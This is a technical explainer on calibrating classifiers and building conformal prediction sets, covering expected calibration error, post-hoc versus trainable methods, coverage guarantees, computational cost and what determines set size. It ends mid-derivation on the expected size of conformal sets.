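# Post-hoc and trainable calibration: computational cost and the informativeness of prediction sets

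## What do calibration and prediction sets mean?

A classifier is a model that assigns an input, such as a photograph or a medical record, to one of a fixed list of labels. Most modern classifiers output a probability for every label and give the most probable one as the answer. People who act on that answer also want to know how much to trust it. One way to help is to correct the probabilities, so that answers with 80% confidence are right about 80% of the time. Another is to return a set of labels instead of a single answer, built to contain the right label at a rate the user chose in advance. Researchers call both of these calibration. Either can take very little computation or a great deal, depending mostly on whether the developer adjusts a finished model or trains a new one.

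Bellotti and Zhao (2025), in *Conformal Prediction and Trustworthy AI*, give the example of a patient who has one of four diseases, A, B, C or D. A plain classifier predicts B. A probabilistic one predicts B with probability 75%, which helps the doctor only if such predictions are right three times in four. A set predictor returns {B, D} at a 95% confidence level, and the doctor can order the test that separates B from D. The base model is the trained classifier behind all three outputs. The label space is the set of possible labels, and K is the number of labels in it, here four.

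### Confidence calibration

A neural network usually computes its probabilities with a final softmax function, which turns one raw number per label (a logit) into positive numbers that add up to 1. These numbers form a probability distribution, but the softmax function does not ensure that they match how often the model is right.

*Understanding Model Calibration* (Pavlovic, 2025) gives a toy example with nine images and three labels: cat, dog and toad. The model's most confident answer is "toad", with probability 0.92, but the true label is "dog". This one error is little evidence of miscalibration, because a calibrated model's answers at 0.92 should be wrong about 8% of the time. Calibration is a property of many predictions taken together. If ten images all get a top probability of 0.7, the model is calibrated at that level when seven of the answers are right and overconfident when only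 four are.

Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, gave the definition that most later work uses. Write $\hat{Y}$ for the top label and $\hat{P}$ for its probability. The model has perfect confidence calibration if

$$\Pr[\hat{Y} = Y \mid \hat{P} = p] = p \quad \text{for every } p \in [0,1].$$

Nobody can check this equation directly, because a confidence that varies continuously almost never takes exactly the same value twice. The usual substitute is the expected calibration error, or ECE. It sorts n predictions into M bins $B_1, \dots, B_M$ by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, with each bin weighted by its share of the predictions:

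$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n} \, \big| \text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m) \big|.$$

Pavlovic's nine images, in five bins of equal width, fall into the top three bins:

| Confidence | Images | Average confidence | Share right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 2 | 0.545 | 0.50 | 0.045 |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 4 | 0.688 | 0.75 | 0.063 |
| 0.8 to 1.0 | 3 | 0.867 | 0.67 | 0.200 |

The weighted sum is about 0.104, where zero would be perfect. It depends on the bins, and using ten instead of five raises it to about 0.176 for the same nine predictions. Having only nine images exaggerates the effect, but sensitivity to binning is one of the most common complaints about the measure.

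Real networks can be overconfident or underconfident. Guo and colleagues compared LeNet, a 5-layer network from the 1990s, with a 110-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100, a collection of small images in 100 classes. LeNet's average confidence was close to its accuracy. The ResNet was more accurate, but its average confidence was well above its accuracy. The training loss probably explains part of this gap. It falls as the network puts more probability on the right label, so a large network that already classifies nearly every training image correctly can still lower the loss by raising its confidence.

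Some newer networks are underconfident. *Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) found this in newer image classifiers tested on the ImageNet benchmark. ConvNeXt, one of the newer designs, reached 86.2% accuracy with an ECE of 0.094, while an older Vision Transformer reached 81.8% with an ECE of 0.038. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) prompted 11 language models released in 2024 and 2025 to attach a probability to their answers. Their average confidence was 88%, and 79% of the answers were right. The models were overconfident on law-school logic puzzles and underconfident on easy science questions. When guessing a person's age at death to within one year, they gave 34.2% confidence against a true probability of 9.6%. A correction that only lowers confidence, or only raises it, would therefore make calibration worse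 on some tasks.

A low ECE also does not show that a model is good. Suppose all K labels are equally common, and a model ignores its input and gives every label probability 1/K. It is right 1/K of the time, so its calibration is perfect. Huang's doctoral thesis at King's College London, *Foundations of Reliable Inference* (2026), uses this case to distinguish calibration from accuracy. With 100 labels, the model is right 1% of the time, yet its ECE is lower than ConvNeXt's. In Pavlovic's example with unequal label frequencies, a model always answers "cat" with confidence 0.7 on a dataset of seven cats, two dogs and a toad. Its ECE is zero, but it never identifies a dog.

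Calibration requires a classifier's stated probabilities to match frequencies, but not to vary from one input to the next. Gupta, Podkopaev and Ramdas (2020) point out in *Distribution-free binary classification* that, with two labels, a classifier that outputs the true probability for each input is perfectly calibrated, and so is one that outputs the overall average for every input.

### Prediction sets, coverage and set size

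A prediction set $C(x)$ is the subset of the label space that a method returns for an input x in place of a single answer. Coverage is the probability that this set contains the true label, $\Pr[Y \in C(X)]$. The user chooses a target coverage of 1 − α, so α = 0.1 means a target of 90%. Set size, also called inefficiency, is the average number of labels in the sets, $\mathbb{E}\,|C(X)|$. Some authors, including Huang, divide it by K to get a fraction of the label space.

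The informativeness of a prediction set is how far it narrows the label space. Coverage alone is easy to get, because a set of all the labels always contains the true one. But a doctor who already knows that the patient has A, B, C or D learns nothing from the set {A, B, C, D}. A single label is the most specific answer, but it misses the true label whenever the model's top choice is wrong. Smaller sets are more informative only when compared at equal coverage, because any method can shrink its sets by missing the true label more often.

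If a model's probabilities were good enough, we could build prediction sets directly from them by adding labels from the most probable downwards until their probabilities add up to 1 − α. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) repeats the folklore claim that this needs full calibration, a much stricter property than the one above. Full calibration concerns the whole list of probabilities. For example, among all inputs that get (0.1, 0.2, 0.7), the three labels must occur 10%, 20% and 70% of the time. Trained models seldom come close to full calibration.

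Even a fully calibrated model can produce large prediction sets. If K labels are equally common, a model that gives every label probability 1/K is fully calibrated. With 100 labels and a 90% target, the recipe returns 90 labels for every input. These sets have exactly 90% coverage but give the user almost no information.

Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and collaborators developed in the 1990s, does not require a calibrated model. It scores each label by how badly the label fits the input according to the base model, and keeps every label whose score falls below a threshold. The threshold comes from a calibration set, labelled examples that the developer kept out of training. Split conformal prediction, now the most common form, leaves the base model unchanged.

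### Marginal and conditional coverage

The conformal guarantee is $\Pr[Y \in C(X)] \ge 1-\alpha$. Tibshirani, Barber and Ramdas (2026), in *Conformal Prediction Through the Lens of Hypothesis Testing*, stress that this probability is taken over the calibration examples as well as the new input and its label. The guarantee therefore holds on average, and is called marginal coverage. It assumes only that the data are exchangeable, meaning that shuffling the examples would not change their joint distribution.

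A method can meet its coverage target on average while often failing on some inputs. Angelopoulos and Bates (2022), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, imagine a population with 90% of people in group A and 10% in group B. Sets that always contain the true label for group A and never for group B have 90% coverage. Huang gives a less extreme example that is more likely in practice, with 99% coverage on easy inputs and 50% on hard ones. If about 82% of inputs are easy, that method also meets a 90% target, but its sets miss the true label for half of the hard inputs, where a doctor would most want help.

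Conditional coverage, a stronger property, rules this out by requiring $\Pr[Y \in C(X) \mid X = x] \ge 1-\alpha$ for every input x. Bellotti and Zhao write that the set {B, D} at the 95% level means the patient has B or D with 95% probability. If that statement is about this particular patient, it requires conditional coverage, but the standard method guarantees only marginal coverage.

Without assumptions about the data, no method can guarantee conditional coverage except with trivially large sets, as Tibshirani and colleagues show from classical testing theory. Strong assumptions make it possible. For example, the textbook prediction interval from linear regression has conditional coverage if the errors follow a normal distribution with constant variance. For classifiers, people settle for a guarantee between marginal and conditional coverage. *Conformal Prediction With Conditional Guarantees*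 (2023) requires correct coverage over a chosen class of reweightings of the inputs. The smallest class gives marginal coverage, and larger classes come closer to conditional coverage.

The practical check is to measure coverage for each group and report the lowest value. Angelopoulos and Bates suggest grouping inputs by known features, such as age band, and also by set size, which requires no features. They also warn that the method with the smallest average set size is not necessarily the best, because it can achieve that size by covering easy inputs too often and hard ones too rarely.

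### Post-hoc and trainable methods

The word "calibration" is confusing because it refers to two different procedures. Correcting stated confidence produces new probabilities, while conformal calibration produces a single threshold and leaves the probabilities unchanged. Both typically use a few hundred or a few thousand held-out labelled examples, and Bellotti and Zhao call a set predictor "well-calibrated" when its sets contain the true label at the target rate. A model can be calibrated in one sense but not the other, since conformal sets built on a badly overconfident network still reach their coverage target.

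The methods for both purposes fall into two families, according to whether the weights of the base model change.

Post-hoc methods leave the trained model's weights unchanged. Temperature scaling, which Guo and colleagues recommended, divides all the logits by one number fitted on held-out data before the softmax step. This softens or sharpens the probabilities but never changes the top label. Platt scaling, an older, related method for two labels, fits a slope and an offset. Histogram binning replaces each probability with the observed frequency of the outcome in its bin. Split conformal prediction is also post-hoc.

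Trainable methods change what the model learns. Some add a term to the training loss that penalises the gap between confidence and accuracy. Bayesian training replaces each weight with a probability distribution and averages the predictions of several sampled versions of the network, so the output reflects uncertainty about the weights. Conformal training penalises the size of the prediction sets, and *Class Adaptive Conformal Training* (2026) applies this penalty to sets above a target size. Some methods fall between trainable and post-hoc. The Laplace approximation, for example, is Bayesian, but it builds its distribution around the weights of an already trained model and so avoids most of the computation of Bayesian training.

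The division between post-hoc and trainable methods does not match the division between guaranteed and merely measured improvement. Among post-hoc methods, split conformal prediction guarantees marginal coverage for any base model, while temperature scaling has no comparable guarantee. Gupta and colleagues proved, for two labels, that no method that fits a parametric curve to the model's output can guarantee calibration for every data distribution, however much calibration data it gets. Such a curve can output any value in a range, so each input may receive a different value, and no finite sample is enough to estimate how often a previously unseen value is right. Histogram binning avoids this problem because it has only a few possible outputs, and each one collects enough examples to estimate a frequency. *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* (2019) fits a curve and then bins its outputs, which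 makes the remaining calibration error measurable.

Temperature scaling offers no guarantee, but it can still work very well. In tests by Hekler and colleagues, it cut ConvNeXt's ECE from 0.094 to 0.016. But on heavily corrupted images it worsened the calibration of another recent model, EVA, raising its ECE by 0.034 over the uncorrected model at the highest severity. Conformal prediction is also vulnerable to such corruption, because its guarantee requires exchangeability, and corrupted test images are not exchangeable with clean calibration images.

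Trainable methods bring measured improvements but no guarantees of their own. Huang notes that Bayesian training helps calibration when the model's assumptions are roughly right, but can do no better than ordinary training when they are not. *Learning Optimal Conformal Classifiers* (2021) trains the model to produce smaller prediction sets, then applies an ordinary conformal step to guarantee coverage.

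Huang calls measured improvements empirical reliability and guaranteed ones certified reliability, and frames the choice among methods as a trade-off between reliability and computational cost. ("Efficiency" in the thesis usually means low computational cost, whereas in the conformal literature it means small sets.) Trustworthy uncertainty estimates tend to require a large model, a new training run or several passes through the network for each input. Small models take less computation to run, but their uncertainty estimates tend to be worse. Conformal prediction's guarantee holds for weak models as well as strong ones, but on Huang's account the prediction sets grow as the model gets weaker and in the extreme include every label.

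## How does conformal calibration work without retraining?

Split conformal prediction uses only the base model's outputs, so it needs no access to the weights. It works on downloaded models and on models available only through an interface that returns probabilities.

### The algorithm

There are four steps:

1. Choose a score s(x, y) that is higher the worse label y fits input x. For a classifier, Angelopoulos and Bates start with one minus the model's probability for the label, $s(x,y) = 1 - \hat{p}(y \mid x)$.
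2. Run the base model on the n calibration examples and compute the score of each example's true label, $S_i = s(X_i, Y_i)$.
3. Sort these n scores and take the k-th smallest as the threshold $\hat{q}$, where $k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$ and the brackets mean rounding up.
4. For a new input x, return every label that scores no higher than the threshold, $C(x) = \{y : s(x,y) \le \hat{q}\}$.

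Suppose a hospital has n = 19 calibration patients and wants 90% coverage, so α = 0.1. Then k = 20 × 0.9 = 18, and the threshold is the 18th smallest score. Say this is 0.85. A label then enters the set if the model gives it a probability of at least 0.15. Two new patients arrive, each with one of the four diseases from the earlier example:

| Disease | First patient: probability | Score | Second patient: probability | Score |
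|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.65 |
| D | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| A | 0.06 | 0.94 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| C | 0.04 | 0.96 | 0.15 | 0.85 |

The first patient gets the set {B, D}. The second gets all four diseases, since even C just reaches the threshold, which rules nothing out for the doctor. The threshold is the same for both patients, and the sets differ because the model spread its probability more evenly for the second.

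A set can also be empty. With a threshold of 0.60, no disease would qualify for the second patient, because even B scores 0.65. The developer can return the top label anyway, which cannot lower coverage.

There is an equivalent way to state the rule, as a hypothesis test. For each candidate label, compute the conformal p-value

$$p^y = \frac{1 + \#\{i : S_i \ge s(x,y)\}}{n+1},$$

which is small when few calibration examples fit as badly as this one would, and keep the label if $p^y > \alpha$. Suppose the hospital's largest calibration score is 0.97. For the first patient, disease A scores 0.94, and only one calibration score is at least that high, so its p-value is 2/20 = 0.10 and it drops out. Disease D scores 0.80. At least two calibration scores are higher, so its p-value is at least 3/20 and it stays.

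### Why the guarantee holds

The proof assumes only exchangeability, which for random variables $Z_1, \dots, Z_m$ means that every reordering σ has the same joint distribution:

$$(Z_1, \dots, Z_m) \overset{d}{=} (Z_{\sigma(1)}, \dots, Z_{\sigma(m)}).$$

Examples are exchangeable if, given their values but not their order, every order is equally likely. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable. So are random draws without replacement from a fixed pool, such as a hospital's past records, although those draws are not independent. Barber's tutorial *Quantifying Predictive Uncertainty Without Distributional Assumptions Via Conformal Prediction* gives the counterexample of a time series in which each value depends on earlier ones, so shuffling it would destroy the pattern.

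Let $S_{n+1}$ be the score of the new input's true label. It has a definite value, but we can't compute it without knowing the label. Because the base model does not depend on the calibration examples or the new input, the $n + 1$ scores come from applying one fixed function to $n + 1$ exchangeable examples. The scores are therefore exchangeable too.

Suppose first that no two scores tie. Then $S_{n+1}$ is equally likely to be the smallest of the n + 1 scores, the second smallest, and so on up to the largest, and each rank has probability 1/(n + 1). The set contains the true label exactly when $S_{n+1} \le \hat{q}$, where $\hat{q}$ is the k-th smallest of the other n scores. This happens exactly when $S_{n+1}$ is among the k smallest of all n + 1, because then at most k − 1 calibration scores lie below it. Hence

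$$\Pr[Y_{n+1} \in C(X_{n+1})] = \frac{k}{n+1} = \frac{\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil}{n+1}.$$

Rounding up adds less than 1 to the numerator, so

$$1-\alpha \;\le\; \Pr[Y_{n+1} \in C(X_{n+1})] \;\le\; 1-\alpha+\frac{1}{n+1}.$$

The hospital has 20 scores, and the set misses the true disease only if the new patient's score ranks 19th or 20th. That has a 2 in 20 chance of happening, exactly the 10% that the hospital allowed. If ties are possible, the lower bound still holds, and the upper bound grows by at most the probability that the new score ties with a calibration score.

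The formula uses n + 1 because the new example is ranked along with the n calibration examples. With ten calibration examples, the ordinary 90% quantile would be the 9th smallest score, and coverage would be only 9/11, or about 82%. The corrected rule uses the 10th smallest score, which gives coverage of 10/11, or about 91%. In the tutorial *Distribution-Free Predictive Uncertainty Quantification*, Dieuleveut and Zaffran (2024) describe the same correction as adding one infinite score, a worst-case stand-in for the new example, to the calibration scores and then taking the ordinary quantile.

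The proof does not depend on the base model's accuracy, so the guarantee holds even if the scores are random numbers. In that case, as Angelopoulos and Bates point out, the prediction set is a random sample of the label space, just large enough to reach the target coverage. The upper bound limits how far coverage can exceed the target but does not limit set size, so it does not prevent this.

The proof requires the developer to keep the calibration examples out of training. A model usually fits its own training examples better than new ones, so calibrating on them would make the scores and the threshold too low, and the sets would miss the true label too often. A subtler mistake is to use the calibration set to choose a model. The textbook *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) includes an exercise in which someone picks whichever of two trained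 models has the lower error on the calibration set, then calibrates it on the same examples. The 1 − α guarantee no longer applies, because the choice favours the model that happened to do well on those examples. A developer should compare models or scores on separate data.

### What calibration costs to compute

Calibrating on n inputs takes n forward passes (runs of the network on one input) and one sort of n numbers. Each new input then needs one forward pass, which the classifier needs anyway, and K comparisons with the threshold. Training a network for 100 passes over a million images takes 100 million forward passes, plus as many backward passes to update the weights. Calibrating it on 1,000 images takes 1,000 more forward passes, or 0.001% as many as training.

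The developer can store the sorted scores and change the target coverage from 90% to 95% by reading a different position in the list. Testing the method also takes little compute. Angelopoulos and Bates recommend checking the coverage over at least 100 random splits of the held-out data into calibration and test examples. Since the model never changes, the developer computes each score once and reshuffles the stored scores for each split.

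### Methods that refit the model

Someone has to label the calibration examples, and the model cannot learn from them. For a model with a million training images, holding back another 1,000 makes little difference. But if a hospital has 200 labelled patients and sets aside 100, it halves its training data, and the weaker model will give larger prediction sets.

Full conformal prediction, the original form of the method, avoids the split by using every example for both training and calibration. To decide whether a label y belongs in the set for a new input x, it adds (x, y) to the n labelled examples, trains a model on all n + 1, scores them with that model, and keeps y if its score passes the usual threshold. It repeats this for every candidate label. When y is the true label, the n + 1 examples are exchangeable, so the rank argument still works, provided that the result of training does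 not depend on the order of the examples. The coverage proof uses only the fit for the true label, but the method has to run the others because the true label is unknown.

Full conformal prediction takes K training runs for every new input, one per candidate label. With 1,000 labels and 10,000 inputs, that is ten million model fits. Angelopoulos and Bates give the number of fits for a single input as (n + 1)·K, but the procedure they describe fits only K models and computes (n + 1)·K scores. Shortcuts exist for a few simple models, such as linear regression, but full conformal prediction is infeasible for deep networks.

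Cross-conformal prediction is a compromise between split and full conformal prediction. It divides the labelled data into folds, and for each fold it trains a model on the other folds and calibrates on the held-out one, so every example is used for both training and calibration. The number of fits equals the number of folds, however many inputs arrive later, but every model must process each new input.

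The method in effect averages the conformal p-values from the different folds. An average of p-values must generally be doubled to be a valid p-value, so the proven coverage drops from 1 − α to about 1 − 2α. In practice, according to Angelopoulos and colleagues, coverage generally reaches 1 − α. A user who needs a proven 90% would have to set the target a little above 95% and accept larger prediction sets.

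Here is how the methods compare for 1,000 labels, 10,000 labelled examples, 10,000 new inputs and α = 0.1:

| Method | Model fits | Forward passes per new input | Proven coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split conformal | 1, or none for a finished model | 1 | 90% |
| Cross-conformal, 10 folds | 10 | 10 | 79.8% |
| Cross-conformal, one example per fold | 10,000 | 10,000 | 80% |
| Full conformal | 10,000,000 | about 10,000,000 | 90% |

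The extra computation in full conformal prediction lets the model train on more data, which may make the prediction sets smaller, but it doesn't strengthen the guarantee. In one respect, the guarantee is weaker than that of split conformal prediction. Angelopoulos and colleagues construct an artificial score for which, with probability close to α, the training set leads to zero coverage on all future inputs. Split conformal prediction rules this out when the examples are drawn independently and the calibration set is reasonably large.

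### How many calibration examples are enough?

The guarantee holds for any n, but for very small n it holds only trivially. With eight calibration examples and α = 0.1, the threshold should be the 9th smallest score (9 × 0.9 = 8.1, rounded up). There are only eight scores, so the threshold is infinite and the set contains every label, however accurate the model is. With nine examples, the threshold is the largest score. In general, a finite threshold requires n to be at least 1/α − 1, which is 9 examples for 90% coverage, 19 for 95%, and 99 for 99%.

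Above the minimum, the remaining problem is luck. The guarantee averages over all the calibration sets that the developer might have drawn, but the developer usually draws one and keeps its threshold for as long as the system runs. If that set happens to contain unusually easy examples, the threshold will be too low for every later input. For independent draws without ties, the long-run coverage of a given calibration set follows a Beta distribution, a standard distribution on the numbers between 0 and 1. Its mean is at least 1 − α and its variance is about

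$$\frac{\alpha(1-\alpha)}{n+2}.$$

At a 90% target, the standard deviation of coverage is 6.5 percentage points with n = 19 calibration examples, 3 points with n = 100 and just under 1 point with n = 1,000. The hospital with 19 patients could easily end up with a system that covers 83% of future patients, even if it followed the procedure correctly. Angelopoulos and Bates consider about 1,000 examples sufficient for most purposes, since coverage then typically lies between 88% and 92%. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that the probability of falling short of the target by Δ or more is at most $e^{-2n\Delta^2}$, so with 1,000 examples the chance of coverage below 85% is under 0.7%.

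A developer who wants coverage to hold for most calibration sets, not just on average, can calibrate to a slightly stricter target. With 1,000 examples, aiming for a little over 91% gives long-run coverage of at least 90% in nine out of ten calibration draws. This guarantee requires independent draws, while the average one requires only exchangeability.

More calibration data makes coverage more predictable, but it does not keep shrinking the prediction sets. As the calibration set grows, the threshold converges to the true 90% quantile of the model's scores, which depends on the model and the score function. Labelling more than a few thousand examples for calibration brings little further gain.

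### When new data differ from the calibration data

Exchangeability fails when new inputs come from a different population than the calibration examples. Bellotti and Zhao describe a bank that builds a credit model on its existing card holders, who are mostly older and male, and then applies it to new applicants, who are younger and more often female. They call this selection bias, and use "population drift" for the case where the population changes over time.

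In the hospital example, the threshold of 0.85 works because the model gives at least 15% probability to the true disease for about 90% of patients. If the hospital starts to receive harder cases and only 75% of them meet this condition, coverage drops to 75%. The sets look the same as before, and nobody will notice until the true diagnoses come in. If the new cases are easier, coverage rises above the target and the sets are larger than they need to be.

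The simplest remedy is to recalibrate on fresh examples from the new population, which takes no retraining and very little computing but does require new labels. Another is to weight the calibration scores, as *Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability* (2022) does, so that some affect the threshold more than others. Angelopoulos and Bates tried a simple version on weather data, predicting temperatures over time with a threshold set from only the most recent scores. Ordinary conformal prediction covered too few of the true temperatures, even before an abrupt change in the data. The weighted version reached its target coverage in steady conditions and recovered quickly after the change. It had no formal guarantee, though, because a coverage bound would require knowing how far the distribution moves between time steps, which they had no way to measure.

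### Why no method can guarantee conditional coverage

No method can guarantee conditional coverage without assumptions about the data. Angelopoulos and colleagues give a short proof of this.

Suppose some method guaranteed conditional coverage for every possible distribution. Let P be the real distribution of images and labels, and assume that no single image has positive probability under P. This is reasonable for photographs, since exactly the same pixels almost never recur. Take any image x and any label y, even an absurd one, such as the label "toad" for a clear photograph of a cat. Define a second distribution P′ that produces the pair (x, y) with a tiny probability ε and otherwise draws from P.

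Under P′, the true label for this photograph is certain to be "toad". Since the method's guarantee covers P′ as well, its set for this photograph must include "toad" with probability at least 1 − α. But the method only sees n labelled examples, and the chance that the odd photograph turns up among n draws from P′ is at most nε. Otherwise the examples look exactly like draws from P, and the method has to treat them in the same way. Since ε can be as small as we like, the conclusion carries over to the real distribution:

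$$\Pr[y \in C(x)] \ge 1-\alpha \quad \text{for every input } x \text{ and every label } y.$$

Adding this up over the K labels gives an expected set size of at least (1 − α)K for every input. With 1,000 labels and a 90% target, the expected size is at least 900 labels, even for the clearest photograph and the best model. A method that ignored the data and returned all the labels 90% of the time and none otherwise would do just as well.

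The result rules out a guarantee that holds for every distribution. A good model can still come close to conditional coverage on real data, but nobody can certify this from the examples alone. In *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (2019), Barber, Candès and colleagues therefore looked for properties between marginal and conditional coverage that are achievable without assumptions. Other methods add an assumption. For example, *Conditional predictive inference with $L^k$-coverage control* (2025) reports that a method by Zhang and Candès gets approximate conditional coverage by assuming that the scores follow a mixture distribution.

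The simplest compromise is to guarantee coverage within groups that the developer defines in advance, such as age bands. Each group gets its own threshold from its own calibration examples, and the rank argument applies within each group. This adds negligible computation, but the amount of calibration data needed grows with the number of groups. If a hospital divides 1,000 calibration patients evenly into 50 groups, each group has 20 patients, and its long-run coverage varies by more than six percentage points from one calibration draw to another. At a 90% target, prediction sets for any group with fewer than nine calibration patients include every label.

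## Why does set size depend on the base model?

Calibration chooses only the threshold and takes everything else from the base model. If the model ignores its input and gives every label the same score, all the labels tie with the threshold. Every prediction set is then the whole label space or, with random tie-breaking at a 90% target, a random 90% of it. A model that also ignores its input but has learned the label frequencies does slightly better. If 70% of images show cats, 25% dogs and 5% toads, it returns {cat, dog} for every image. This set contains the correct label for 95% of images, but the user learns nothing about any particular image from it.

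### Accuracy and the tail of errors

A useful model ranks the labels by how well they fit the input. The prediction sets must then include enough of the top-ranked labels to contain the true label 90% of the time. Their size depends on the model's accuracy and on how far down it ranks the true label when its top guess is wrong.

Suppose the method returns the top m of 100 labels for every input. The model has accuracy a, and whenever its top guess is wrong, the true label is equally likely to hold any of the other 99 ranks. The coverage is

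$$a + (1-a)\,\frac{m-1}{99}.$$

When the model is 80% accurate, the sets must include the true label for half of its errors to raise coverage from 80% to 90%, so they must include half of the remaining ranks. The model in the last row of the table is wrong as often as the one in the row above, but when it is wrong, the true label is always among ranks 2 to 5.

| Accuracy | True label's rank when the top guess is wrong | Labels needed for 90% coverage |
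|---|---|---|
| 95% | anywhere from 2 to 100 | 1 |
| 80% | anywhere from 2 to 100 | 51 |
| 60% | anywhere from 2 to 100 | 76 |
| 60% | from 2 to 5 | 4 |

A model with 60% accuracy can give far smaller sets than one with 80%. Zhang and Bates (2026), in *Conformal Prediction Sets Quantify Information Gain*, found a similar case on synthetic data with 40 labels, which they built to have a long tail of unlikely but possible labels. They gave a classifier its input features one at a time and compared ways of choosing the next feature. Choosing for accuracy gave an average accuracy of 76.8% and sets of 3.61 labels at 90% coverage. Choosing at random gave only 67.2% accuracy but smaller sets, 3.05 labels, because the true label was more often among the top five. Choosing the features that shrank the sets most gave 2.24 labels at 75.0% accuracy. But on CIFAR-100 images, choosing for accuracy gave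 sets only slightly larger than choosing for small sets, 12.87 labels against 12.68.

Fixed-size sets also include unnecessary labels on easy inputs. Take the 80% model again, and suppose that it is always right on about 80% of inputs, while all 100 labels are equally likely on the rest. If its confidence distinguishes the easy inputs from the hard ones, the method can return one label for each easy input and about half of the labels for each hard one. The average set then has 11 labels instead of 51, with the same ranking and accuracy.

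### The smallest possible sets

Sadinle, Lei and Wasserman (2016), in *Least Ambiguous Set-Valued Classifiers with Bounded Error Levels*, worked out the smallest sets that anyone could achieve. Let p(y | x) be the true probability of label y given input x. Among all rules with coverage of at least 1 − α, the one with the smallest average set size returns every label whose true probability reaches a common cut-off:

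$$C^*(x) = \{y : p(y \mid x) \ge \lambda\},$$

with λ chosen so that coverage is exactly 1 − α. They derived this from the Neyman–Pearson lemma, the classical result on the most powerful statistical test. Zhang and Bates reach the same sets by a shorter route. They charge a rule one unit for each label it returns and 1/λ units for each miss:

$$\text{loss} = |C(x)| + \frac{1}{\lambda}\,\mathbf{1}\{Y \notin C(x)\}.$$

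With λ = 0.1, a miss adds as much to the loss as ten extra labels. For a given input, including a label adds 1 to the expected loss, and leaving it out adds p(y | x)/λ. Including it gives a lower expected loss exactly when p(y | x) is above λ, so the rule is to include those labels.

These sets therefore have the smallest average size for their coverage. Any other rule has an expected loss at least as high. If its coverage is also at least as high, its expected penalty for misses is no higher, so its expected penalty for included labels must be at least as high, and its sets are at least as large on average.

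In effect, the rule favors the labels that add the most coverage. Including a label with probability 0.6 on one image adds more coverage than including a label with probability 0.1 on another, so clear images get short sets and ambiguous ones get long sets. The rule can leave rare labels poorly covered, much as marginal coverage can leave a small group poorly covered. In an example from Sadinle and colleagues, two classes overlap, one of them makes up 95% of the data, and the sets often miss the other. To address this, they use a separate cut-off for each label.

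Split conformal prediction with the score 1 − p̂(y | x) includes every label whose estimated probability p̂(y | x) is at or above a threshold. If p̂ equaled the true probability p and the calibration set were large, these sets would be the smallest possible on average for their coverage. With a large calibration set, any excess size therefore comes from errors in p̂.

Sadinle and colleagues bound the effect of those errors. Let η be the largest error in the estimated probabilities over all inputs, and n the number of labelled examples. Under their conditions, the probability that an input and its true label fall inside one of the two sets (estimated and optimal) but not the other is at most

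$$c\left(\eta^{\gamma} + K\sqrt{\frac{\log n}{n}}\right),$$

where c is an unspecified constant and γ describes how densely the true labels' probabilities cluster around the cut-off. The result also holds for split conformal prediction. It shows that sets approach the optimum as the estimates improve, but it does not help much in predicting set size for a real network. The error η has to be small for every input at once. For a nearest-neighbour classifier on inputs with d ≥ 3 dimensions, they give an η of order $(\log n / n)^{1/(2d)}$. With ten dimensions and a million examples, this is 0.57 before any constants, and a photograph has thousands of dimensions.

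### Ambiguity and model error

Zhang and Bates's loss also gives an exact account of where the labels in a real model's sets come from. Let λ now be the probability cut-off that calibration produced for this model, and let ε be the miscoverage, the share of new inputs whose set misses the true label. Then

$$\mathbb{E}\,|C(X)| = H_\lambda + D_\lambda - \frac{\varepsilon}{\lambda}.$$

The first term is the lowest expected loss that any rule can reach with these inputs:

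$$H_\lambda = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{y} \min\left\{1, \frac{p(y \mid X)}{\lambda}\right\}\right].$$

Zhang and Bates call it conformal entropy. It measures ambiguity that no model can remove. The term D_λ is the extra loss from building sets with p̂ instead of p, and it is zero for a perfect model. The last term is a reduction for misses, since a rule that misses more often can return fewer labels.

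Here is a case with three labels. A clinic's patients have disease A, B or C, and half of them have a typical scan and half an atypical one. The true probabilities are:

| Scan | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical | 0.92 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Atypical | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.10 |

The target coverage is 90%, and the calibration set is large. A perfect model gets a cut-off of 0.40. Patients with typical scans get {A} and those with atypical scans get {A, B}, so the average set size is 1.5. Coverage is 92% for typical scans and 90% for atypical scans, which averages to 91%. The sum inside H_λ is 1 + 0.04/0.4 + 0.04/0.4 = 1.2 for typical scans and 1 + 1 + 0.1/0.4 = 2.25 for atypical scans, which averages to 1.725. The miss rate is 0.09, so the credit for misses is 0.09/0.4 = 0.225. Subtracting it from 1.725 gives the average set size of 1.5.

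Now suppose a model is underconfident on typical scans, with probabilities (0.40, 0.30, 0.30), and overconfident in A on atypical ones, with (0.65, 0.25, 0.10). It never ranks a less likely disease above a more likely one. Calibration has to lower the cut-off to 0.25, because 0.30 would cover only 75% of patients. Typical scans now get all three diseases and atypical ones get {A, B}. The average size rises to 2.5 and coverage to 95%. The average size splits into 2.5 = 1.86 + 0.84 − 0.20. The 0.84 comes from the typical scans, where B and C are each worth only 0.04/0.25 = 0.16 of a label but each adds a full label to the set.

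Every rule has a loss of at least H_λ, so a perfect model with the same miscoverage could reduce the average set size by at most D_λ labels. For this clinic, no improvement to the model could cut the average by more than 0.84 labels without lowering coverage below 95%.

The equation is exact, but it applies to the plain probability score, and its terms depend on the true probabilities, which researchers know only for data they have generated themselves. On their real datasets, Zhang and Bates had to use the model's own probabilities instead, which amounts to assuming that D_λ is zero.

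### Predicting set size from the scores

A developer can still predict set size without knowing the true probabilities. Dhillon, Deligiannidis and Rainforth (2024), in *On the Expected Size of Conformal Prediction Sets*, derived an exact formula for the expected size. Since the threshold is the k-th smallest of n calibration scores, a label enters the set exactly when at most k − 1 of them are lower than its own score. Let F(r) be the probability that a true label scores below r. For independent calibration examples, the number of lower scores follows a binomial distribution, and so

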